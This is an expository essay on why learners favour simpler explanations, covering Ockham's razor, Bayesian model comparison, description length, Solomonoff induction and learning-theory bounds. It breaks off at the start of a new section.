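# Why learners prefer simpler explanations: simplicity biases in learning and causal inference

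## What does it mean for a learner to prefer simpler explanations?

A learner, such as a scientist, a child or a computer program, observes a finite number of cases and has to draw conclusions about others. Many rules fit the observed cases but disagree about the rest, and learners of all these kinds often settle on a rule that looks simple. Philosophers discuss this habit as Ockham's razor, or the principle of parsimony, while machine learning researchers usually call it *simplicity bias*.

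Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 come with the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The line y = 2x fits all three pairs. So does the cubic y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at each of the three inputs. At x = 4 the line predicts 8 and the cubic predicts 14. Multiplying the product by any number c gives another rule that fits, and its prediction at 4 is 8 + 6c. So for every possible fourth output, there is a rule that fits the first three pairs and predicts that output. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data. More data eliminates some rules but leaves others. A fourth output of 8 eliminates the cubic, but if the product includes another factor, (x − 4), the resulting rule fits all four pairs.

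Most people answer 8, although other answers are also consistent with the three pairs. They choose 8 because of an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner choose one hypothesis (a candidate explanation or predictive rule) over another that fits the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in much this way in 1980, and *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) starts from his definition. The term is not pejorative, since a learner with no bias would have no basis for any prediction at x = 4. Not every inductive bias favours simplicity. For example, a program that copies the output of the nearest case it has seen will answer 6. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards hypotheses that are simple by some stated measure, whether or not anyone designed it into the learner.

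The preference for simpler explanations is old, but people have measured simplicity by counting different things. Aristotle preferred, other things being equal, the demonstration that starts from fewer postulates. William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English friar, wrote that plurality should not be posited without necessity. The Latin formula *entia non sunt multiplicanda praeter necessitatem* ("entities are not to be multiplied beyond necessity") appears nowhere in his works, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham* points out; it comes from John Punch, an Irish Franciscan writing in 1639. Ockham's own principle was also weaker than most modern ones, because it allowed a thinker to refrain from positing an entity but not to deny that the entity exists. Newton applied the principle to causes, admitting only as many as are true and sufficient to explain the appearances.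 Sober (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor*, describes later uses of the idea in statistics. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations a higher probability before any data come in, and in 1973 Hirotugu Akaike published a formula that uses a model's fit and its number of adjustable parameters to estimate how well the model will predict.

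### What "simple" can mean

At least six measures are in use.

| "Simple" means | Example |
|---|---|
| few entities or unexplained causes | One burst pipe accounts for both the damp ceiling and the weak shower; a roof leak plus a faulty pump makes two causes. |
| few parameters (adjustable numbers) | A straight line has two, its slope and its intercept; a cubic curve has four. |
| a short description | "Write 01 five hundred times" replaces a thousand digits; the record of a thousand coin tosses usually has no such shortcut. |
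| a smooth or small-norm function | Where two thermometers always agree, weighting their readings by 1 and 1 predicts the same as weighting them by 101 and −99, with far smaller weights. |
| a class of low capacity | Rules of the form "yes above some threshold" cannot fit the labels yes, no, yes at 1, 2 and 3; rules that may list any numbers they like can fit every labelling. |
| a causal graph with few arrows | Rain → wet road → skid has two arrows; an extra arrow from rain straight to skid makes three. |

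The norm of a function here is the overall size of its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Capacity is how flexibly a class of hypotheses can fit arbitrary data, so it is a property of the class rather than of any single hypothesis in it. For example, the line y = 2x belongs both to the class of straight lines and to the class of polynomials of every degree, but the second class has greater capacity because it also includes curves the learner could have chosen.

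None of these measures is as objective as it looks in a table. Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down, depends on the code used. Krakauer, in *The Unstable Foundations of Simplicity*, takes the whole modern principle of parsimony to be a statement about compressibility, and on that view the whole principle depends on the choice of code. Counting entities is also difficult, as Alan Baker explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*. Philosophers usually count kinds of thing rather than individual things, so the count depends on how one divides the world into kinds. For example, it is unclear whether a particle made of familiar sub-particles in a new arrangement is a new kind. The comparison is straightforward only when one theory posits everything its rival does and something more, but far more often each theory posits some things that the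 other doesn't.

The choice of variables matters just as much. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) describe a broken vase in two ways. In one, kinetic energy turns into local stress, the stress exceeds the toughness of the material, and cracks spread through a network of countless molecules. In the other, the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. Both are accurate. Lange and Kording conclude that the world is remarkably simple when described in causally relevant variables, and that most everyday events have one cause or a few. This is weaker evidence for a simple world than it sounds, because people chose those variables for being useful to them. Lange and Kording more or less grant this, since they treat a causal model as a tool of a limited agent rather than a picture of the world as it truly is.

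Two measures of simplicity can also rank the same pair of hypotheses in opposite orders. Baker gives the example of Neptune. Before anyone had observed it, other planets strayed from the orbits predicted by the laws of celestial mechanics. Astronomers could explain this by adding an unseen planet or by complicating the laws. Complicating the laws is simpler if we count entities, while adding a planet is simpler if we measure the length of the laws. Baker thinks such trade-offs are typical, because extra entities often allow a shorter theory. Neptune turned out to exist, but adding a planet doesn't always work. When astronomers tried it to explain Mercury's orbit, the unseen planet did not exist and the laws did need changing.

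A dispute about chimpanzees has the same structure and is still open. In experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues, a person took food away when they saw or heard a chimpanzee reach for it, and the chimpanzees came to choose ways of reaching that the person could not perceive. Some researchers infer that chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see. Sceptics reply that the chimpanzees need only have learned how people behave, which everyone agrees they can do. Each side claims parsimony. The sceptics posit no extra mental capacity, while their opponents use one explanation for many experiments where the sceptics need a new one for each. Sober concludes that different notions of parsimony can favour different explanations. An appeal to simplicity cannot settle the dispute until the two sides agree on what to count.

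### Causal models, interventions and modularity

The arrows being counted belong to a *causal model*, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a *mechanism* for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. If the igniter is on and the meat is in place, three variables are enough to describe the grill: the gas level (G), the flame (F) and how well the meat cooks (M). Each is on a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 is low (or rare) and 3 is high (or well done). The arrows run G → F → M, and the mechanisms are F = G and M = F. If the gas is at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

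An *intervention* is a change that someone imposes on one variable or mechanism from outside while leaving the others alone. Suppose the cook bypasses the gas and makes a low flame with a little kerosene and a match. In the model, F = 1 replaces F = G, and M = F stays. The gas remains at 3 and the meat comes out rare. A guest who sees the low flame may infer that the gas is low, but the cook can't infer anything about the gas from the flame, having set it without using the gas.

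Observation alone also underdetermines the choice between the chain and a fork in which the gas controls the flame and the meat separately (G → F and G → M, with M = G). Anyone who only watches the grill will find all three numbers equal every time, and both models fit that record without error. Both have two arrows, so a preference for sparse graphs doesn't help choose between them. The kerosene case distinguishes them, because when the flame is forced down to 1 and the gas stays at 3, the chain predicts rare meat and the fork predicts well-done meat.

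The model could represent the intervention because one equation could be removed without changing the other. This property is called *modularity*, which means that a system is divided into parts that can be changed or reused separately. Researchers apply the term to causal models, the world and learners, but showing that one of these is modular doesn't show that the others are.

*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) treats modularity as part of what a causal model means, and the independence of mechanisms in nature as a further conjecture. Anyone who writes the two grill equations as a causal model is therefore claiming that one can be replaced without changing the other, which could be false of the actual grill.

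Whether the world is modular is a factual question. The conjecture that it is usually takes the form of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) states this principle in two parts: intervening on one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) traces the first part to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The mechanisms can be independent even when the variables they connect are not. For example, gas and flame rise and fall together perfectly, but blocking the burner does not change how a given flame cooks meat.

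In some systems, intervening on one part can also change the mechanisms that govern other parts. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of a patient's immune response to a virus. A modeller might start by assuming that a fixed mechanism determines the response from the presence of the virus, but the immune system can alter that mechanism over time without any outside intervention. If an intervention elsewhere in the body triggers such a change, predictions that held the mechanism fixed will be wrong. We can't tell from a definition how much of the world behaves like the grill and how much like the immune system.

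A learner's own structure is another separate matter. For example, one program might store a single table giving the state of the meat for each of the four gas settings, while another stores two tables, one giving the flame for each gas setting and the other giving the state of the meat for each flame. Both predict equally well on the gas grill. On a charcoal grill, the single table is useless because every entry starts from a gas setting, but the second program can still use its table from flame to meat. Two tables of four entries take more storage than one, though, so for the gas grill alone the less modular program has the shorter description. An engineer can also build a learner out of separate modules and train it on a system that has none. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* connects the structure of the world to that of the learner by recommending the conjecture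 about the world as an inductive bias for deep neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the weights in many layers of simple units.

### Three separate questions

Whether learners prefer simpler explanations, what produces that preference, and whether it leads to truth or good prediction are separate questions. Arguments about simplicity go wrong when they use evidence on one of these questions to answer another. Suppose a draughtsman owns only a ruler, so he draws a straight line through any set of points that allows one. Watching him draw is enough to show that he has a simplicity bias, but we have to look in his toolbox to find its source. Whether his lines predict the next point depends on where the points came from, which we can't learn from his drawings or his tools.

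Baker cites two studies of scientists' attitudes to simplicity. In a survey of 25 Nobel laureates in economics, almost all replied that simplicity played a role in their research, while interviews with 40 scientists found a range of attitudes. These studies are evidence of what scientists say, but it is harder to observe what they do when two theories fit the evidence equally well, partly because such ties are rare. The question also applies outside science, to learners who state no preference. Sober mentions the conjecture that something like Ockham's razor helps film viewers see solid objects that move and persist in a series of still, flat pictures.

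A learner may prefer simpler explanations for several reasons, and observing the preference does not show which one applies. A designer may have written a penalty for complexity into a program. The bias may also follow from how the learner represents hypotheses, without anyone intending it. People may have learned it from cases where simple rules worked. Only the last of these causes gives an obvious reason to expect the preference to succeed, and only in cases like those past ones.

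Opinion divides sharply on whether the preference is any good. In his online notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016), the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that people clearly prefer simpler theories, but that it is much less clear whether the preference has any merit. He thinks experience flatly contradicts the hope that the truth is simple. He is more sympathetic to the idea that the razor guides inquiry efficiently even in a complicated world. Baker distinguishes an epistemic razor, on which it is rational to *believe* the simpler theory, from a methodological one, on which it is rational to *work with* it. Shalizi's position fits this distinction, since someone can accept the methodological razor and reject the epistemic one.

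A false hypothesis can also predict better than a more flexible one. Suppose a scientist has five noisy measurements of a relationship that curves slightly. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but because it fits the noise too, it may miss a sixth point badly. A straight line misses all five by a little and may land closer to the sixth, although it is the wrong shape. Akaike's formula concerns this kind of predictive success, and choosing the line on such grounds gives the scientist no reason to believe that the relationship is straight.

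The answer may also differ from field to field. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who thought Occam's razor useful in physics but dangerous in biology. Sober has long argued more generally that an appeal to parsimony is only as good as the background assumptions about the subject, and that the reasons for it in one context may have nothing to do with the reasons for it in another. If he is right, the razor's successes in physics are not a reason to use it in biology.

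## Do probability theory and data compression favour simpler hypotheses?

Sober holds that appeals to parsimony need assumptions about the subject under study. Two arguments for preferring simpler hypotheses seem not to need these assumptions, because they rest on mathematics that applies to any subject. One uses the rules of probability and the other uses the length of messages, though much of the second is the first expressed in different units.

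### Why flexibility costs probability

Bayesian statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief and use Bayes' theorem to revise it when data come in. To compare two models, they take the odds they gave the models beforehand and multiply them by the *Bayes factor*, which is the ratio of the models' marginal likelihoods. The *marginal likelihood* of a model is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over its parameter values under the prior (the probabilities that the statistician assigned to those values before seeing any data). For data D and a model M with a parameter θ,

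P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets six heads, in the order HHTHTHHTHT. On one model the coin is fair, so each of the 1,024 possible sequences has probability 1/1024. On the other, the coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. For a given θ the sequence has probability θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴, and the average over all values of θ is

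∫₀¹ θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ dθ = 6! 4! / 11! = 1/2310.

The data therefore favour the fair coin by 2310 to 1024, or about 2.3 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 69% confident that the coin is fair.

The flexible model does worse here even though it includes a value of θ that fits better. At θ = 0.6 the sequence has probability 1/837, which is higher than 1/1024. But the average also includes values such as θ = 0.1, where the probability is less than one in a million.

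Counting sequences gives the same numbers more quickly. A uniform prior on θ makes every total from zero to ten heads equally probable, so each total has probability 1/11. The 210 sequences with six heads share that 1/11 equally, so each has probability 1/2310. Only ten sequences have nine heads, so each of those has probability 1/110. Nine heads would have favoured the flexible model by 1024 to 110, or about 9.3 to 1.

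| Heads in ten tosses | One such sequence, fair coin | One such sequence, unknown bias | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 6 | 1/1024 | 1/2310 | 2.3 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | 1.3 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | 2.1 to 1 for unknown bias |
| 9 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | 9.3 to 1 for unknown bias |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/11 | 93 to 1 for unknown bias |

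MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, illustrates the general case with two curves, which show the probability that a simple model and a flexible model assign to each possible data set. The flexible model can accommodate more data sets, so its curve is wider. Each model's probabilities must add up to one, so the wider curve is also lower, and the simple model tends to assign higher probability to data that both models can account for. MacKay's figure was schematic, but Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, later computed a real version for a toy problem.

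The coin matches this picture if the horizontal axis is the number of heads. The fair coin has an 89% chance of landing heads between three and seven times, compared with 45% under the flexible model. But if the axis shows the 1,024 separate sequences, the fair coin's curve is the flat one. The argument therefore depends on the fact that each model's probabilities must sum to one, not on which curve is wider. Any probability the flexible model assigns to lopsided sequences can't also go to balanced ones.

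Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, traces the history of this argument and credits the physicist Stephen Gull with splitting the marginal likelihood into two factors. The first is the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter value. The second, the *Occam factor*, is the marginal likelihood divided by the first. With six heads, the best fit improves on the fair coin by a factor of 1.22, but the Occam factor is 0.36, so the product is 0.44, which favours the fair coin by 2.3 to 1. With nine heads, the best fit improves on the fair coin by a factor of about 40 and the Occam factor is 0.23, so the product is about 9, which favours the coin with an adjustable bias.

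Wrinch and Jeffreys built in their preference for simple equations by giving them higher prior probabilities. In the coin example, the two models could start with equal prior probabilities. Edwin Jaynes in 1979, and Adrian Smith and David Spiegelhalter in 1980, noticed that Bayes' theorem produces a form of Occam's razor even without a prior preference for simplicity. MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, proposed using this effect to choose between neural network designs. Psychologists have since tested whether people's judgments penalise complex hypotheses in the same way.

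But the prior for θ affects the size of the penalty and can change which hypothesis the data favour. The publisher Green Tea Press has a worked example, following MacKay, of a euro coin that came up heads 140 times in 250 spins. If "biased" means that every value of θ is equally plausible, the data favour the fair coin by about 2.1 to 1. If it means that θ is either 0.4 or 0.6, they favour bias by 1.3 to 1. Setting θ to the observed 0.56 raises this to 6.1 to 1, but that is cheating, because nobody would have chosen 0.56 before seeing the spins. None of these ratios is strong evidence.

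### Probabilities as code lengths

A sender who wants to transmit data in as few bits as possible should give short code words to probable messages and long ones to improbable messages. The best length for a message with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so eight equally probable messages need three bits each. Conversely, a message with a code word of L bits can be assigned the probability 2⁻ᴸ. These probabilities add up to at most one as long as the receiver can tell where each word ends.

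A code designed for a fair coin uses 10 bits for every sequence of ten tosses. A code designed for the flexible model uses log₂ 2310 = 11.2 bits for a sequence with six heads and log₂ 110 = 6.8 bits for one with nine. Each bit of difference corresponds to a factor of two in probability, so the fair coin's code being 1.2 bits shorter for six heads corresponds to the same odds of 2.3 to 1 in favour of the fair coin.

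The Finnish statistician Jorma Rissanen built a method of inference on this correspondence in 1978. His principle of *minimum description length* recommends the hypothesis H that makes the total

L(H) + L(D | H)

as small as possible, where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data with the help of the hypothesis. Suppose the sender first states the coin's bias to the nearest tenth. There are eleven possibilities, so this takes 3.5 bits. Given a bias of 0.6, the sequence with six heads takes another 9.7 bits. The total is 13.2, and it would have been cheaper to treat the coin as fair and send 10. With nine heads the total is 3.5 + 4.7 = 8.2 bits, and stating the bias pays for itself.

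These totals are longer than 11.2 and 6.8 because the two-part code is wasteful. After announcing a bias of 0.6, the sender still reserves code words for sequences with two heads or ten. If the sender announces the number of heads instead, the receiver only needs to know which of the 210 sequences with that many heads occurred, and the total drops to 3.5 + 7.7 = 11.2 bits, exactly the Bayesian figure. Later versions of Rissanen's method often use a single code for a whole class of hypotheses, partly to avoid this waste.

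More data do not automatically favour the more flexible model. If a coin lands heads 510 times in 1,000 tosses, a code that assumes a fair coin takes 1,000 bits to record the tosses, and one that assumes the best-fitting bias takes 999.7 bits. A code for a coin of unknown bias takes 1,004.4 bits, because it must also cover the other possible biases.

More data can also justify a more complicated hypothesis. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) argues this for children learning grammar. English speakers say "He's taller than she is" but never "He is taller than she's". A child who assumes that "is" can always contract will never hear a sentence that contradicts the assumption, yet children seem to learn the restriction without anyone correcting them. The looser rule reserves code words for sentences that nobody says, which makes the code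 words for real sentences longer. If the restriction takes 50 bits to state and saves half a bit each time the construction comes up, the savings equal those 50 bits after a hundred occurrences. Beyond that, the shortest total description includes the more complicated rule.

### Paying for each prediction

A sender can also encode data without stating a hypothesis. In *prequential* coding (the statistician Philip Dawid coined the word in 1984 from "predictive" and "sequential"), the sender predicts each item from the earlier ones and uses log₂(1/p) bits to encode an item to which it gave probability p. The description length is the total number of bits.

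For the coin of unknown bias, the right prediction after h heads in n tosses is that the next toss will be heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). In the sequence HHTHTHHTHT, the first head had probability 1/2 and costs one bit. The second had probability 2/3 and costs 0.6 bits. By then the learner expects heads with probability 3/4, so the tail that comes third costs two bits. The ten probabilities multiply to

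(1 · 2 · 1 · 3 · 2 · 4 · 5 · 3 · 6 · 4) / (2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 · 8 · 9 · 10 · 11) = 1/2310,

and the payments add up to 11.2 bits. Any other order of six heads and four tails gives the same total.

This holds for every probabilistic predictor, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given those before it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that the losses on the individual items therefore always add up to the code length of the sequence. The Bayesian penalty on the flexible model can also be understood as the loss from predicting badly while it learns the bias from the tosses. Researchers can likewise treat neural networks as compressors, because a network that assigns probabilities to the next item also defines a code.

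Fowlie applies the same decomposition to an example that Jeffreys made famous, a ball falling under gravity. One law for the distance it has covered by time t is quadratic, s = ut + ½at², and the other adds a cubic term, ct³. Fowlie finds that the first of four measurements favours the quadratic law by a factor of only 1.2, the second by 2.9, the third by about 18 and the fourth by about 2. Together they favour it by about 120 to 1. The third measurement has the largest effect because the first two are enough to narrow down the quadratic law's two unknowns, u and a, so that law makes a sharp prediction for the third. The cubic law has another unknown, c, and still allows almost any result. After three measurements, both laws predict the fourth fairly well.

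### The shortest program and Solomonoff's prior

Each code so far has covered one family of hypotheses, such as coins or polynomials. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed a measure that covers everything a computer can describe. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal computer, one that can run any program written for any other. Most strings have a high complexity for their length, because there are fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

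No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a programmer could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits and print that string. The search program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction because no program that short can print a string that complex.

Solomonoff wanted to use these ideas for prediction. Imagine feeding a universal computer U with random bits, as if someone had typed a program by tossing a coin. A particular program p of length l(p) comes up with probability 2^(−l(p)), so a program ten bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as probable. Solomonoff's prior probability for a sequence x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

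M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over the programs p whose output on U begins with x.

Hsu and colleagues adapt the old image of monkeys at typewriters by having the monkeys type computer programs instead of Shakespeare. M(x) is the probability that a program typed this way produces output beginning with x. It is a sum over programs, each counted only up to the point where x has appeared. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x). Long programs keep some weight in the sum, which is why Marcus Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* lists the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits, alongside Ockham as a source of the idea.

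In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this method converges on the truth under a wide range of conditions. The proof relies on a property of mixtures that the two coin models can illustrate. If each model has a weight of one half, the mixture's probability for any sequence is half the sum of the two models' probabilities. This is at least half the better model's probability, so the mixture's code is at most one bit longer than the better model's. For the sequence with six heads, the mixture's code takes 10.5 bits, compared with 10 for the fair coin alone.

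Solomonoff's prior amounts to a mixture of the same kind over all the processes that a computer can simulate, including random ones, and it gives each process μ some weight w(μ). If μ generates the data, encoding the data with Solomonoff's predictions takes on average at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits more than encoding them with μ itself. For a process that takes a 500-bit program to describe, the excess might be roughly 500 bits. This bound covers the total over an endless series of predictions, so the average excess per prediction must shrink towards zero. With probability one, the predictions approach the true probabilities.

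However, nobody can run Solomonoff's method. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, and no computable predictor could match the method's guarantee. Sterkenburg presents a simple version of a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, the program works out the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and chooses a bit with a probability of one half or less, so the predictor never gives the correct bit more than a 50% chance. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because it isn't computable. A program can produce a series of approximations to the method's predictions, but nobody can tell from the series how close the latest one is.

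### What if the language were different?

The length of the shortest program for an object depends on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. Given an interpreter for language B written in language A, every program in B also runs in A with the interpreter in front. The shortest program in A is therefore longer than the shortest in B by at most a constant number of bits, which is the same for every object.

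For long data this may be reassurance enough, since a fixed number of bits becomes negligible as the sequence grows. But the comparison between two coins in ten tosses came down to 1.2 bits, and a language in which "fair coin" took two bits more to express than "coin of unknown bias" would reverse it. Interpreters for real programming languages can take thousands of bits. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two languages and let the data grow, the complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix the data first and then choose the languages, the two complexities can differ by any amount.

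Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", published in 1955, shows what such a reversal would mean. An object is *grue* if it is green and examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the second implies that any emerald not examined before 2100 is blue.

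"Green" looks simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman answered this by adding a second word, *bleen*, for objects that are blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Speakers who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" more complicated, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise". If each definition takes 30 bits, a prior based on description length favours green emeralds by about a billion to one in English and grue emeralds by the same margin in the other language. Until 2100 no emerald can shift these odds, because both hypotheses give every observation the same probability. Solomonoff's theorem holds for both sets of speakers. Whichever of them is wrong will incur a loss of about 30 bits on the first emerald examined after that date and then predict well, but the theorem doesn't help anyone decide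 beforehand which colour to expect.

We can see that something is green without consulting a calendar, and that may be a good reason to prefer our language. But this reason comes from how human eyes work rather than from the theory of description length. Goodman himself favoured "green" because people have used it in far more past predictions, which is also a fact about people, in this case about their history.

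Attempts to find one natural universal computer have not succeeded. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reports that the physicist Markus Müller looked for a version of Solomonoff's prior that does not depend on the choice of machine and concluded that it is impossible to remove this dependence entirely. Solomonoff long considered the dependence a serious flaw, but by 2009 he had accepted the choice of machine as a subjective part of the prior.

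Defenders of Solomonoff's prior have good answers to each of its two problems separately. They reply that versions of the prior based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computers can approximate the prior even though it is uncomputable. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge with one another. The exact versions' predictions do converge with probability one on data from any computable source, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions, there are particular sequences on which their predictions never converge.

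### Does convergence vindicate the razor?

Solomonoff proved that his predictors, which favour short programs, are reliable. Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that we can't conclude from this proof that favouring short programs is what makes a predictor reliable, though a standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi comes close to doing so.

Sterkenburg's argument uses a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, who showed that the same set of predictors can be described in two ways. One can build them from random programs on a universal computer, as Solomonoff did. Or one can list the processes whose probabilities a computer can at least approximate from below, give each a positive weight by some similarly computable rule, and mix them. Changing the computer in the first description is equivalent to changing the weights in the second. The second description doesn't refer to short programs,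 and it shows where the reliability comes from. Any Bayesian mixture over a countable list of hypotheses (one we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on) converges on the truth if the truth is in the list, with the same kind of bound. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's predictors assume that the data come from a computable process and are reliable if that assumption holds, so their reliability doesn't come from a preference for simplicity.

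Suppose we reverse the weights of the million shortest hypotheses in some language, so that the longest of them gets the weight the shortest had. Within that range, the new predictor gives more weight to more complicated hypotheses. It still converges in every case where the old one did, although the bounds are different.

Probability theory does still support a weak form of Occam's razor. The weights a learner gives to hypotheses can't add up to more than one, and there are infinitely many hypotheses but only finitely many of any given length. So beyond some length every hypothesis must have a very small weight, whatever the learner prefers. This rules out a prior that favours longer hypotheses without end, but it doesn't restrict how the learner ranks any particular set of rivals. A learner who gives short programs more weight will also lose less when a short program generated the data,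 and more when a long one did. Because data are limited in practice, this difference could matter a great deal, but favouring short programs helps only if processes that are simple in the chosen language are common enough in the world.

On a universal computer, an output's probability is closely tied to how short its description is, but *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) finds that more limited machines rarely produce some simple patterns. For one such machine, a finite-state transducer (a device with a small fixed memory), predictions based on complexity were right only 63% of the time. The paper concludes that the argument for preferring simpler hypotheses still holds in such settings but is weaker. If natural processes resemble limited machines more than universal computers, the argument would be weaker for them too.

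### Do Bayesians need a second penalty?

Solomonoff's weights explicitly penalise long hypotheses, but in the coin example a preference for simplicity arose without such a penalty. The statistician Radford Neal concluded in 1996 that Bayesian inference will automatically apply Occam's razor to the extent that the razor is valid, so Bayesians need not worry about it. Fowlie agrees.

The falling ball shows why an extra penalty could do harm. Fowlie's odds of 120 to 1 came from a prior that allowed the cubic coefficient c to be large, with a typical size of 50 m/s³. That prior might suit a sheet of paper fluttering to the ground. But if the cubic term stands for a possible change in the strength of gravity over time, a physicist would expect c to be tiny. With a prior concentrated near zero, the two laws predict almost the same measurements, so the automatic razor favours neither. Someone with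 good reason to think that gravity is changing should prefer the cubic law despite its extra parameter, and a penalty for that parameter would count against what they know. Jaynes made the same point in 1979, when he warned that it is easy to invent cases in which Bayes' theorem contradicts Ockham.

But the automatic razor does not penalise a hypothesis with no adjustable parameters, because there is nothing to average over. One such hypothesis, proposed after seeing the ten tosses, is that the coin was bound from the start to land HHTHTHHTHT. It gives the data a probability of one, which is 1,024 times the probability under a fair coin. It is still absurd, because before the tosses there was no more reason to propose it than any of the 1,023 other hypotheses of the same kind. Sharing the prior probability equally among all of them exactly cancels its advantage. Counting bits does the same,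 since it takes 10 bits to state which sequence the coin was bound to produce and none to state the data afterwards, the same total as for a fair coin.

A follower of Neal can say that this correction is ordinary care in choosing a prior, not a second Occam's razor. That seems right but incomplete, and part of the dispute is about what to call a penalty. But the correction came from a judgment about how many rivals the hypothesis had and how to divide belief among them, not from the marginal likelihood. Choosing a language for measuring description length requires the same kind of judgment.

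Some Bayesians would rather not choose between a simpler and a more complicated model. In the blog post *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that once he has set up a model, he likes to keep all of it, perhaps shrinking some coefficients towards zero but not removing them. He allows that MacKay may still be right at a deeper level, because a coefficient of 0.02 takes fewer bits to write down than one of 2.13. If so, Gelman still favours simplicity, but measures it by the size of the coefficients rather than the number of parameters.

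## Can a preference for simplicity be justified without assuming that the world is simple?

If favouring short programs helps only where simple processes are common, defending the razor seems to require assuming that they are common, which would be circular. Kelly (2007) argues in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* that we don't need the razor if we already know that the truth is simple, and otherwise have no obvious right to assume it. Two arguments are meant to avoid this circularity. One, from statistical learning theory, concerns accurate prediction from a limited sample. The other, Kelly's own, concerns the route a learner takes to the truth.

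### When training error is a good guide

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the foundations of statistical learning theory around 1970. In its most basic problem, a learner sees a sample of labelled cases, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and picks a rule for labelling new ones from a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it considers. The theory assumes that all the cases, in training and in later use, are independent draws from one source, but assumes nothing about what that source is like. A rule's *training error* is the share of the sample it mislabels, and its *true error* is the probability that it mislabels a new case.

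For one hypothesis chosen in advance, training error approaches true error as the sample grows. But a learner chooses after seeing the sample, which favors hypotheses that fit it by luck. A useless rule that is right half the time has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten cases in a sample right. Out of two million such rules, about 2,000 will do so on average, and a learner looking for a perfect score may well pick one. The learner therefore needs *uniform convergence*, which means that training error is, with high probability, close to true error for every hypothesis in the class at once.

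The calculation is easiest for a finite class in which some hypothesis is perfect. Suppose the learner picks any hypothesis that fits the whole sample, and wants 95% confidence that its true error is at most 5%. A hypothesis with a higher true error than that gets each case right with a probability below 0.95, so it fits m cases with a probability below 0.95ᵐ, which is itself below e^(−m/20). If the class has N hypotheses, the chance that at least one of the bad ones fits the sample is below N e^(−m/20). This is no more than 0.05 when

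m ≥ 20 (ln N + ln 20).

A learner choosing among the roughly 2.1 million descriptions of up to 20 bits needs about 350 examples. Raising the limit to 200 bits increases the number of descriptions to about 3 × 10⁶⁰, but the learner still needs only about 2,850 examples, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of descriptions. Each extra bit adds about 14 examples.

If no hypothesis in the class is perfect, the learner can pick the one with the lowest training error, a method called *empirical risk minimisation*. This takes more data. With about 3,650 examples, the learner can be 95% confident that every hypothesis in the 20-bit class has a training error within five percentage points of its true error. The true error of the hypothesis it picks is then at most ten points higher than that of the best in the class.

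### Small classes of complicated hypotheses

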